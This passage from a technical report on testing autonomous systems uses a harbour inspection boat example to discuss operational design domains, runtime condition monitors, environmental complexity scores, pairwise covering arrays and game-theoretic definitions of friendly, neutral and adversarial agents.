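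Simulators can reproduce the traffic from a stored random seed, but the system's own behaviour may also vary. Wen and colleagues ran each setting 32 times, combining eight seeds for the game with four for the language model. The six-layer model separates roads and buildings from traffic, so testers can keep the roads and buildings fixed over many recordings of the same place and vary only the traffic.

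Another method is to record real vessels and replay their tracks. This works well for testing whether the boat detects them, but less well for testing who gives way, because a recorded skipper cannot react when the boat does something new.

### How evidence expires

A correct result can stop applying when the rule changes over time. The Department of Defense guidebook covers a related problem under the heading "Mission Evolution". Its historical example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. An autonomous system may have no operator to make such an adaptation, so testers have to find out whether the system can. One of the guidebook's hypothetical examples is a surveillance aircraft that navigates by GPS and was built for a low-intensity conflict, but is now needed where GPS is unavailable.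 Another is a ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that has to drive in the United Kingdom or on roads without markings.

Sending the vehicle from America to Britain, where traffic already kept to the left, changes the target operational domain but not the world, so it is not non-stationarity in the strict sense. The old results still hold for American roads, but they don't show whether the vehicle can drive on British ones. The guidebook's list of causes also includes new enemy equipment and tactics, which do change how the world behaves. It warns that commanders may use a system where it doesn't work, or leave it unused where it would.

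Evidence can also become outdated because the system changes. The guidebook's example is a vehicle that learns in service and starts avoiding brown surfaces after getting stuck on fallen branches. Test results for such a vehicle are only a "snapshot", even if the terrain never changes.

How quickly a result expires depends on how fast the rule can move. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) puts a limit η on the total change since training, for every state and action:

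Σ |P_t(s′ | s, a) − P₀(s′ | s, a)| ≤ η, summed over all *s′*

The probability of any outcome of a single step therefore changes by at most η/2. Over a patrol of *H* steps, the probability of completing the patrol changes by at most *H*η/2, provided the boat still makes decisions the same way. With 20 steps and η = 0.01, the limit is 0.1, so if the true completion rate was 95% at the time of the trials, it is now at least 85%. If η grows by 0.001 a day, this guaranteed minimum falls to 85% after ten days and 75% after twenty.

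This is a worst case, and the real rate may barely have changed. The calculation also requires a figure for how fast the harbour can change, which the trials do not provide. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that change is gradual, which is reasonable for air currents around a glider, one of their examples, but not for sudden changes such as a new law taking effect.

One remedy is to keep testing after the buyer has accepted the system. The guidebook recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and teams that deliberately try to make the system fail, but acknowledges that this takes staff and money and may disrupt normal operations. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a regulator approve pairs of a use and a context, and add or withdraw pairs as evidence comes in. In one example, a delivery drone that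 loses its radio link must land wherever it is, and might come down on a delivery robot. Buildings block the signal more often in a city than in a suburb, so the drone could get permission for the suburb first.

### Monitoring the conditions during use

To monitor its ODD at run time, a system has to estimate the current value of each ODD attribute, compare it with the permitted values and fall back if any value is not permitted. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) applies these steps to driverless trucks that travel between depots. For example, a truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall must respond to it with a minimal risk manoeuvre, which stops the vehicle in a condition that reduces the risk of a crash.

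Each step can fail separately. Suppose a truck recognises heavy snowfall 90% of the time, always makes the comparison correctly, and completes 95% of the manoeuvres it starts. It responds properly to 0.90 × 1 × 0.95 = 85.5% of heavy snowfalls. A test that switches on the fallback by hand would miss the larger weakness, which is the 10% of heavy snowfalls the truck doesn't recognise. The paper proposes tracking the success rate of manoeuvres in service, and warns that a low detection rate for heavy snow could directly affect the remaining risk.

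*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because a stopped vehicle may still carry more risk than people are willing to accept. The alternative to stopping is the reduced mode that ISO 34503 allows. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that trigger this mode before normal operation becomes unsafe.

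Waymo's experience with floods in 2026 shows why the timing of a response to changed conditions matters. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). A recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles followed, and in May the company suspended service in six cities after more cars encountered floodwater in Atlanta. The company told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live weather and adjusts its operations accordingly. In November, floods again affected its cars, and several caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

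WDBO's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported a pause days later, from the morning of 23 November, because of forecast storms and high tides. Cancelling rides in advance is a fleet-wide fallback that avoids having to find somewhere safe to stop in a flooded street. It works for tides and large storms, which people can forecast, but less well for a burst water main.

### Recognising ODD attributes in camera images

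Estimating the attributes is difficult because there are so many, and training a separate detector for each would take enormous effort. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could recognise the attributes without special training. They collected ten images for each of 232 attributes. These covered signs, road markings, scenery, weather and conditions that may cause trouble, such as signs that are hard to read, but not moving things, for which good detectors already exist.

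The first experiments varied the instructions given to one model, GPT-4o. Given a plain list of all the attributes, it found the labelled attribute in 40% of the images. Dividing the task among five "experts", each a separate request with its own part of the list, raised this to 59%. Adding explicit reasoning steps for each expert raised it to 73%, but needed about 24,000 tokens of instructions per image. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered the score to 36%.

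With the best instructions, the four models scored as follows. The first column shows the share of labelled attributes each model found in all the images, and the second shows the share it found in the weather images alone. The other columns show results on Mapillary Vistas, an existing collection of street images with fewer types of object, and more common ones. Precision is the share of a model's detections that were correct.

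| Model | All 232 attributes | Weather only | Mapillary: share found | Mapillary: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The models rank differently on different attributes. Maverick did best on weather despite coming third overall, so a harbour operator concerned about fog might choose a different model from a city operator concerned about lane markings. The 232-attribute test does not measure false alarms, because each image has only one label even if it shows several attributes. False alarms matter because an unnecessary stop in dense traffic is dangerous.

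Ünal and colleagues conclude that finding 73% is not good enough for a monitor in a vehicle, but could be useful for checking a route in advance, with people correcting the mistakes. Newer models have since replaced all four, so current models would probably score higher. Most of the images show daytime scenes, so the results provide little evidence of how well a model would monitor conditions at night.

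### A system outside its envelope, or a wrong envelope

Even a system that estimates every attribute perfectly may get into trouble, either because it has left its operating envelope (the range of conditions it can handle) or because its model of that envelope is wrong. Leahy and colleagues call for methods to tell these cases apart, and note that existing monitors were not designed to do so.

The two cases need different responses. If the inspection boat runs into fog, it can return to port and resume work when the fog clears. Suppose instead that a new breakwater has changed the currents, and the boat now struggles even in clear weather, daylight and light traffic. Every attribute its monitor checks is within limits, so it raises no alarm. Waiting won't help, so the port has to correct the description and repeat the trials.

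An experiment on aircraft landing shows that the written boundary of a system can be a poor match for its real limits. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three monitors for a program that finds the runway in a camera image. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are inside the ODD. The second checks for out-of-distribution inputs, which here are images whose brightness and similar properties are unusual compared with the training images. The third checks inside the program for signs of a mistake.

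The program made errors on about 20% of 2,212 test images. The ODD monitor rejected 20.5% of the images as outside the ODD (4.6% with errors and 15.9% without). The error rate was therefore about 22% among rejected images and just under 20% among accepted ones, so rejection barely predicted whether the program would fail. This result shows that an ODD's boundary needs testing as much as the system inside it. It does not show that ODD monitoring fails in general, because the ODD also covers weather and light, which this monitor could not check.

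Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected 31% of all the images when the program had handled them correctly. Dario and colleagues consider this too many for safety-critical use. In a second test with artificial fog, the monitor for unusual images caught nearly all the errors at the heaviest setting, but it also unnecessarily rejected two-thirds of all the images.

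Robots that learn their behaviour from data raise the same difficulty. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) assumes that they will inevitably meet out-of-distribution situations, and presents Sentinel, a monitor for detecting failures of unknown kinds. In *RoboHarn-Evo* (2026), a vision-language model judges whether a robot arm has gone out of domain for its current subtask. A closed drawer could then be normal for "open the drawer" but a sign of trouble for "put the cup in the drawer". The model only classifies the situation, and other parts of the system handle recovery. Leahy and colleagues also stress that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened, but something else must decide whether to brake earlier, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether.

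A record of failures can show whether the envelope is wrong, which a single failure seldom does. In the trials, one of the 80 patrols on quiet days failed. Suppose three of the next 20 quiet patrols fail with every attribute within limits. If nothing had changed and the four failures had fallen at random among the 100 patrols, the chance of three or more being in the last 20 would be about 2.4%. That is reason enough to investigate, though the cause could still be the breakwater, an unlisted attribute or a worn propeller.

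Leahy and colleagues want the system itself to check whether such changes have weakened its original verification, and to warn its users if they have. It might also run new simulations or tests to update the verification. Engineers would then have to verify the part of the system that performs these updates.

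## Simple and complex surroundings

Before a system can rely on staying inside its design conditions, somebody has to test it in those conditions, and there may be far too many to test. If the port describes its harbour with ten attributes, each with four possible values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. One boat patrolling nonstop would need 239 years to spend two hours in each.

The port may not need to test all 1,048,576 combinations. If each attribute acts alone, so that dense fog either makes the boat fail or doesn't, whatever the wind and traffic, then four patrols are enough to test every value. The first patrol uses the first value of every attribute, the second uses the second, and so on. But if success can depend on all ten attributes at once, the port has to test every combination. Environmental complexity therefore depends on both how many features of the surroundings matter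 to the task and how strongly they interact.

The difficulty also grows when the right response depends on features the system cannot observe, such as whether a skipper has read the port's procedure. Structure reduces the difficulty by making one feature predictable from another. If the harbour has four zones and vessels can head in four directions, there are 16 possible combinations. One-way lanes that allow a single direction in each zone would cut these to four, as long as skippers keep to the lanes.

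### The environmental axis of ALFUS

ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems) is a framework from a working group that NIST sponsored from 2003. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) rate a system on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its surroundings, and its independence from people. They argue that independence alone is not enough, because a washing machine can run a wash cycle without anyone's help but is not highly autonomous.

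One of their measures of the surroundings is the "solution ratio", the number of choices open to a robot divided by the number that serve its mission. In miles of flat, harmless fields every direction works, so the ratio is 1. Where no choice works, it is infinite. If the harbour boat can pick from twelve headings and only two lead safely between the moorings, the ratio is 6.

The ratio doesn't measure how hard it is to carry out a correct choice. A railway and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, so Huang and colleagues add a level of difficulty. They rate a bridge as "highly restrictive" if it is 5% wider than the vehicle, or another percentage that practitioners agree on. This approach depends on the vehicle, although they call it system-independent. The 5% is a share of the vehicle's width, and which choices are correct depends on what the vehicle can do.

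Their other approach lists attributes, including terrain, weather, electromagnetic interference, traffic and enemy fire, with draft scales for a few. The scale for obstacle density, for example, runs from under ten to a thousand obstacles per square kilometre. Huang and colleagues only list types of soil, and they concede that clay may be easy to cross until hard rain makes it almost impassable. This is an interaction between soil and weather, and the working group had set such interactions aside for now. The draft scales therefore measure the number of features much better than how they interact.

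A summary scale runs from 0 to 10 but describes only levels 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The description of level 4 uses the word "simple" and that of level 7 uses "complex", so a rater must already know which surroundings are complex. Combining scores also takes judgement. A harbour that scores 2 for terrain and 10 for traffic has an average of 6 but a maximum of 10. Huang and colleagues usually average, but accept that a minimum or maximum may sometimes be better. They allowed only weights of zero and one until there were guidelines for weighting.

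In *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023) found the ALFUS metrics somewhat open to interpretation and replaced them with measurements. They tested seven small drones indoors, recording the light level, the number of obstructions and the cross-section of passages. They sorted each measurement into overlapping low, medium and high bands. A doorway of 2 square metres, for instance, is about 26% "low" and 58% "medium". Others can check the measurements, but the team chose where each band begins and ends.

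The results also count against a single ranking of the drones. Drone E tied for the best score in flights through doors and windows, and had the lowest score of the five drones tested in corridors and similar confined spaces. (For lack of data, the team rated every drone as fully remote-controlled, so the scores say little about the drones' own decisions.)

The ALFUS vocabulary is still available in SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025). SAE has listed the document as "stabilized" since June 2025, a status for documents it no longer reviews regularly.

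### Grades from A to E, and other scores

*Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) grades surroundings from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). Its taxonomy is meant to work for drones as well as cars. It divides the surroundings into natural and man-made features, and each of these into things that change, things that stay fixed, and noise or interference. Man-made information, such as GPS guidance, is a separate class.

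The grades are based on criteria such as lighting, weather and geography, but the article sets no thresholds between grades and gives no rule for combining a good grade for light with a bad one for wind. A calm night and a bright day with gale-force winds might both be graded C, though success in one would be poor evidence about performance in the other. Al-Shareefy and colleagues also used engineering judgement to add attributes that earlier lists lacked. One of their attributes is the tilt of the horizon in the camera image, which depends on how the drone is flying as well as on the landscape.

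*Supplemental Taxonomy for SAE L3-L4* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses the letters A to E, but to rate how well a self-driving car adapts to its surroundings rather than to describe a place. Experts judge how favourable the built, natural and traffic conditions are, and the framework compares their judgements with the perception abilities that safe driving would require.

Many researchers measure the complexity of surroundings by counting features. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports studies that used the number of lanes, the route length and the number of vehicles, or the number of turns and agents. In a scoring table in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), a simple scene with up to three moving agents scores 0.10 for interaction, and a varied one with nine or more scores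 0.75.

*DEV* (2025) points out that a group of pedestrians chatting on the pavement may add less complexity than one pedestrian walking towards a crossing, which is a good reason to distrust such counts. The paper instead defines complexity as the share of a driver's mental, perceptual and physical resources that safe driving would require. This definition is closer to what a tester wants to know, but how to calculate that share accurately is still an open question.

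Some scores already take the vehicle into account. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) averages three components, for the environment, road obstacles and other road users, and the last rises with the test vehicle's speed. *Highway Readiness Assessment for SAE Levels of Automation and V2X Notification* (2026) rates each attribute of a 100-metre stretch of road as 0, 1 or 2. It then applies weights from a survey of experts, with one set for cars that assist a driver and another for cars that mostly drive themselves, so the same stretch can get two different scores.

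Complexity is also different from danger. *CAR-VLA* (2026) presents a driving system and uses an AI model to assess complexity and danger separately in about 103,000 scenes. An odd junction in poor visibility may be complex even when nothing is on a collision course, and a simple, straight road becomes dangerous when the car ahead brakes hard. The system reasons at length about complex, low-risk scenes but uses a compact format for high-risk ones, which need a fast response.

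### Covering every pair of values

Unlike these scores, combinatorial coverage gives the port a way to choose which patrols to run. If the port assumes that no failure needs more than two particular values to coincide, such as fog and an ebb tide, it needs a set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once.

Ten attributes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. Each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations in all. One test sets one value for each attribute, so it covers 45 of the 720. Covering all of them takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

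Sixteen tests are too few. With only 16, no pair of values could appear twice, so each value of each attribute would have to appear in exactly four tests. Any one test would then share its visibility value with three others, its light value with three others, and so on, for a total of 30 matches across the ten attributes. There are only 15 other tests, so at least one of them must match the first test on two attributes, which repeats a pair.

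Covering every pair of values for the port's ten four-valued attributes takes at least 21 tests, and 28 are enough. The lower bound holds because seven four-valued attributes need 21 tests, according to *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019). To reach 28, the port can start with 16 tests that cover all the pairs for five four-valued attributes. It sorts its ten attributes into five couples and gives both members of a couple the same-numbered value. This covers everything except pairs of different values within a couple. Twelve more tests cover those, one for each way to choose a first value and a different second value. Each test gives the first value to the first member of every couple and the second value to the second member. NIST notes that, apart from pairs of two-valued attributes, mathematicians generally don't know the smallest possible size of such sets.

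Twenty-eight patrols take 56 hours, against 239 years for the full set. The saving depends entirely on the assumption about pairs:

| Values that must coincide to cause a failure | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Most that 28 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 100% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 44% |
| 5 | 258,048 | 252 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.003% |

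If the boat fails only when fog, darkness, an ebb tide, an east wind and a passing ferry coincide, a test set with 100% pairwise coverage will probably miss the failure. A report that gives a coverage figure should also say how many attributes the testers combined at a time.

Some pairs of values cannot occur. The harbour has three two-valued attributes (visibility, light and traffic), and four tests can cover all twelve pairs of their values, but one of those tests requires a busy night, which this harbour never has. Covering the remaining eleven pairs takes five tests. Since only six combinations occur in the harbour, testing pairs instead of every combination saves just one patrol.

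Each test in such a set is also a fixed list of values, with no order or timing. The boat has time to slow down if fog arrives before a ferry, but may not if the fog arrives while the ferry is crossing. Both patrols are listed as "fog, ferry". If conditions change three times during a patrol, the boat passes through four combinations, and there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible sequences. The list also leaves out chance. A boat that fails half the time in fog at night has a 50% chance of passing if it is tested on that pair only once.

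### Why a random sample may not help

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* that testers cannot rely on conditions drawn at random, even though pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a sample of a thousand. They wrote the paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that advises the US government.

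They start from the state-space explosion. In a test of an autonomous system, the surroundings, the mission, the contents of the machine's memory and its possible actions can combine in too many ways to list. Traditional experimental design can't guarantee adequate coverage because the system's responses are too complex and nonlinear. Random sampling also fails, because nobody is likely to know how often each combination occurs, "even in the absence of an adversary".

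The number of possible combinations matters less here than not knowing how often each one occurs. A hundred random patrols give the same confidence interval whether the harbour has a thousand combinations or a million, just as a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate for a country as for a city. But unlike a pollster with a list of voters, the port has no list of future patrols to sample from. A tester who gives each of the 1,048,576 combinations an equal chance will mostly test conditions that the harbour rarely or never has, and drawing more tests in the same way would not correct the error.

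The argument is weaker for a system already in service. Every ordinary patrol samples the harbour's real conditions, so the port can estimate the boat's success rate from its log without knowing any of the frequencies. Sparrow and colleagues were concerned with military systems, whose users may not know where the next conflict will be. Even for the port, the log covers only this harbour in the seasons so far and contains few examples of rare failures.

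A larger fleet adds less evidence than one might expect from its size. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same moment. A hundred identical boats in one fog bank therefore provide far less evidence than a hundred independent trials.

Traditional testing still works for simpler machines such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a sensor reading with a threshold. Testing becomes harder as designers add sensors and let the software control more of the vehicle.

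### Search, simulation and assurance arguments

If testers can't sample the space, they can search it for problem areas. Sparrow and colleagues want efficient ways to do this, for instance by searching along the boundary between success and failure. A search can show that the boat fails when a ferry passes in fog, but not how often that happens.

Simulation makes it practical to test many more conditions. In *AgentDrive* (2026), a language model writes driving scenarios to a specification that sets the road layout (such as a tunnel or a mountain pass), the vehicle's objective, one of three traffic densities and one of three difficulty levels. A scenario is therefore labelled "easy" or "hard" before any vehicle has driven it.

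Other researchers measure difficulty by putting robots into the simulation. *Evaluating Dynamic Environment Difficulty for Obstacle Avoidance Benchmarking* (2024) places robots at sampled positions among moving obstacles and records how long they last before a collision. This captures continuous changes that a count of obstacles at the start would miss. *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation* (2020) uses thousands of simulated runs with widely used navigation programs to train a model that predicts how difficult a new place would be, and checks the predictions with a physical robot.

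An assurance argument combines tests with whatever else engineers know about the system. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of weapons containing explosives, which armed forces accept after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. Nobody could run enough tests to demonstrate such a figure. The comparison makes autonomous systems look somewhat easier to assure than they are, since engineers understand explosives much better than the inside of a trained neural network. This is partly why Sparrow and colleagues also call for instruments that record a machine's perception and reasoning. If the boat hits a dinghy, the port needs to know whether the boat failed to see it, misjudged its course or chose a bad manoeuvre.

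Knowing the parts can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose engineers can show that five of the ten attributes affect only what the boat detects, and the other five only how it handles. They can then test detection in 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations and handling in another 1,024, for a total of 2,048. The depot trucks in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* are a recent example, because testers can measure how often a truck recognises heavy snow separately from how often it stops safely. The argument fails if engineers miss a link between the parts, such as wind, which pushes the boat sideways and also throws spray onto its cameras.

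### An empty sea and a foggy harbour

An open sea in clear weather with one other boat is about as simple as physical surroundings get. But if the hostile skipper steers that boat and picks one of four manoeuvres at each of ten moments, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible encounters, as many as there are combinations of the ten attributes. A neutral skipper could produce the same encounters but would not be looking for the one that defeats the inspection boat, as the hostile skipper would.

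This sea would rate as nearly empty on a count of obstacles per square kilometre. ALFUS lists adversaries among the things that make a mission complex, but it lists enemy fire and decoys under the environment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes overlap. A tester can avoid the confusion by describing the physical surroundings and the other decision-makers separately, so that no one takes a low figure for the surroundings to mean that the test is easy.

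How much fog complicates the surroundings depends on the sensor. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists fog, rain and snow among the conditions that make it hard for software to detect objects in camera images. Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, single out cameras and laser scanners as the sensors that bad weather distorts. Waves from a common type of marine radar pass through fog with little loss, because they are about three centimetres long and fog droplets are around a hundredth of a millimetre across.

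A bright, choppy afternoon with many small fibreglass boats can reverse the order. The waves clutter the radar picture and fibreglass reflects radar poorly, but a camera can pick the boats out easily unless the sun is low. (Hawkins gives bright sunlight at oblique angles as a reason to include lighting in an ODD.) Which of the two days is more complex therefore depends on whether a boat navigates by camera or by radar.

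Complexity therefore depends on the surroundings, the system and the task together. Huang and colleagues came close to this view when they observed that a large vehicle crosses a ditch more easily than a small one, while the small one may cross a narrow bridge more easily. The number of foggy days and the density of small craft in the harbour, however, are the same whichever boat the port buys, so the port can give those figures to every maker who bids for the contract. A grade such as "C" or "level 7" would have to be recalculated for each boat. Even the difficulty scores in *Benchmarking Metric Ground Navigation*, which come from actual runs, measure difficulty for the navigation programs used in those runs, and a place that was easy for them could still be too hard for a robot with different sensors.

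## What makes another decision-maker friendly, neutral or adversarial

A drifting pallet and a hostile skipper can both end up in the inspection boat's path. If the boat changes its route, the skipper may try something else, but the pallet just drifts with the wind and current. Later editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook treat something as another agent, rather than an object, if its behaviour is best described as pursuing a goal and its success depends on what the system does. The hostile skipper counts as an agent because he succeeds only when the boat fails. The owner of a pleasure craft also counts, because he wants to reach his mooring without a collision, and that depends partly on the boat. The captain of a trawler ten miles away has goals too, but the boat doesn't affect them, so a tester can treat the trawler as a moving object.

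### Telling a decision-maker from an object

Something can react to the boat without being a decision-maker. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A magnetic mine reacts to the magnetic field of a passing ship, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would trigger in the same way if it were filled with sand instead of explosive. The decision-maker is the person who laid the mine, who would not have laid it knowing it was full of sand, and who may have left the area years ago.

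Kenton and colleagues' definition depends on what something would do in circumstances that may never arise, but a tester often has only a record of what it did. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses behaviour alone. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. The paper describes a system either as a "device", which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an "agent", which optimises a function, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description. It illustrates the method with the movements of an object in a small grid world.

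The port could make a similar calculation for an unidentified object near its boat. Suppose that 1% of such objects are vessels following the boat and the rest are adrift. When the boat changes course, a follower turns towards it 90% of the time, and a drifting object happens to move towards it 25% of the time. If the object turns towards the boat five times in a row, the odds that it is a follower are

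(0.01 / 0.99) × (0.9 / 0.25)⁵ ≈ 6.1,

which is a probability of about 86%. After two turns the probability would have been only 12%. The calculation assumes that a drifting object's movements are independent of each other, so a steady current could make a pallet look like a pursuer.

Almost any behaviour fits some goal if the goal can be strange enough. One could describe the pallet as wanting to visit exactly the positions the current carries it to. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Orseau and colleagues address this with a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to goals with short descriptions. The pallet's supposed goal would get less weight than "stay near the boat" because describing it would take a long list of positions.

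*Measuring Goal-Directedness* treats goal-directedness as the extent to which a system can be seen as optimising a goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises Dennett's view as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether something is a goal-directed agent, only about how well that description fits its behaviour. This suits testers, who can use whichever description better predicts the next encounter. They can predict a ferry's position well from its timetable on most days, but if the inspection boat breaks down in front of it, they need to consider the captain's wish to avoid a collision.

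### The stochastic game

Mathematicians describe several decision-makers in changing surroundings with a stochastic game, a model that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. For the inspection boat (player 1) and one other skipper (player 2), it consists of:

- a set of states *s*, such as the positions and speeds of both vessels;
- a set of actions for each player, such as "hold course" and "give way";
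- a reward for each player, r₁(s, a₁, a₂) and r₂(s, a₁, a₂), which measures how good the result is for that player;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), which now depends on the actions of both players.

The decision processes in section 3 had only one player, so their transition rule included the skipper's behaviour along with the physics. A stochastic game separates the two. If the skipper chooses action a₂ in state *s* with a fixed probability π(a₂ | s), the boat in effect faces the one-player rule

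P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over all a₂.

In section 3's example, 70% of skippers gave way in May and 50% in July. Suppose the boat holds course and passes safely 99% of the time if the other craft gives way, but 80% of the time if it doesn't. It then passes safely in 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 93.3% of encounters in May and 89.5% in July. A tester who has measured the 99% and the 80% needs only a new count of how many skippers give way to update the overall rate.

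That shortcut works while the skipper's probabilities stay fixed. A skipper who wants the boat to succeed or fail has a reason to change them when the boat changes its behaviour. Three common definitions of such an attitude are based on the side a decision-maker belongs to, its goals, and how it responds to the system.

### Attitude by affiliation

Armed forces sort the vessels and aircraft they detect largely by whose side they are on. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), a standard for map symbols, lists six "standard identities" for a track, the recorded movements of something on a display. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2525E* (2022) has since replaced that edition. The 2014 definitions, most of which come from a NATO agreement, are in substance:

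| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Friend | Belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group |
| Assumed friend | Probably a friend, judging by its characteristics, behaviour or origin |
| Neutral | Appears neither to support nor to oppose friendly forces |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile, judging by its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality |
| Hostile | Appears to be a threat to friendly forces, judging by its characteristics, behaviour or origin |
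| Unknown | Evaluated but not identified |

A decision-maker counts as friendly by membership alone, whether or not it helps anyone. It can be labelled hostile because of its behaviour, so the categories aren't based purely on affiliation. The hostile label doesn't by itself permit anyone to attack.

The standard has names for tracks whose behaviour does not match their side. A "faker" is a friendly track acting as hostile for an exercise, and a "joker" is a friendly track acting as a suspect. Both get the red symbol used for hostile and suspect tracks. If the port hired a skipper to obstruct its boat during trials, he would be a faker. A "traveler" is a vessel that remains suspect even though it behaves normally and follows a recognised route.

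US joint doctrine also labels whole environments. An environment is permissive if the host country's military and police have control and are willing and able to assist the operation. It is uncertain if the host government's forces lack fully effective control of the territory and population, and hostile if they do not have control. The uncertain and hostile labels are easy to misread because they apply whether those forces favour or oppose the operation.

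A harbour under firm and helpful police control is therefore permissive even if one skipper obstructs the inspection boat every day. Everyone the boat meets in an area with no effective government may let it through, but the area is still hostile. A planner can use these labels to judge whether help is likely to come, but can learn little from them about the attitudes of the people a robot will encounter. "Hostile intent" is even narrower in joint doctrine, where it means the threat of imminent use of force, so a skipper who merely gets in the way does not show it.

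Affiliation is practical to use because testers can often look it up. They may be able to identify a vessel by its flag, registration number or radio transponder before it has done anything.

### Attitude by goals

In a stochastic game, a definition by goals compares the two players' rewards. If r₂ = r₁, the players share a goal and are in effect a team. If r₂ = −r₁, each player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. The rewards are unrelated if the other player's gains have no systematic connection with the system's.

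Most encounters fall between these extremes. When the inspection boat and a pleasure craft meet at a narrow harbour entrance, a collision would harm both, but each would prefer to go first, so their interests only partly align.

Comparing two decision-makers' rewards is not enough to tell whether they are adversaries, because the environment also matters. Suppose two skippers want the only free berth, and the one who gets it scores 1 while the other scores 0. Their scores always add up to 1, so their interests are as opposed as in a zero-sum game. If a second berth becomes free, both can score 1 and the conflict disappears, although neither skipper's wishes have changed.

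A simple formula separates wanting the berth from wanting the other boat to fail:

r₂ = g + λr₁

Here *g* is the other skipper's own gain, such as having a place to moor, and λ is how much he cares about the inspection boat's success in itself. He is friendly if λ is positive, neutral if it is zero, and adversarial if it is negative. The competitor has λ = 0 and a saboteur has a negative λ, whether there is one berth or two.

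We can't observe a skipper's λ directly, but an experiment may reveal its sign. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome as intended if the agent adapts its behaviour when someone fixes that outcome in advance. Suppose the port announces that the inspection boat will not get a berth today, whatever happens. The competitor, who wants the berth, still comes to moor, but a saboteur who wanted only to keep the boat out no longer has a reason to come. The paper adds that this test is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as rational. It would be less reliable for a drunken skipper, who might come anyway.

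### Attitude by response

Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, look for a definition of attitude that works outside zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, calling the other player an adversary is clearly justified, because the best strategy is to assume that the other player will minimise one's payoff. In other games the payoffs are not tied together in this way, so it is much less obvious when a player is adversarial. Ortega and Legg define attitude by how the environment reacts to the agent's private strategy.

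A strategy here is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its actions. It is private because others see only the chosen action, but an environment might still learn about the strategy from past experience or by spying. For example, an ordinary skipper gives way after seeing the inspection boat turn north, while a hostile skipper who knows that the boat goes north nine days in ten can be waiting there before it leaves its berth.

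The agent chooses an action *x* and the environment chooses an action *z*, which together give the agent a payoff U(x, z). Each side starts with a habitual strategy *Q* and ends with an actual strategy *P*. The objective function is

J = E[U(X, Z)] − (1/α) D(P(X) ‖ Q(X)) − (1/β) D(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z))

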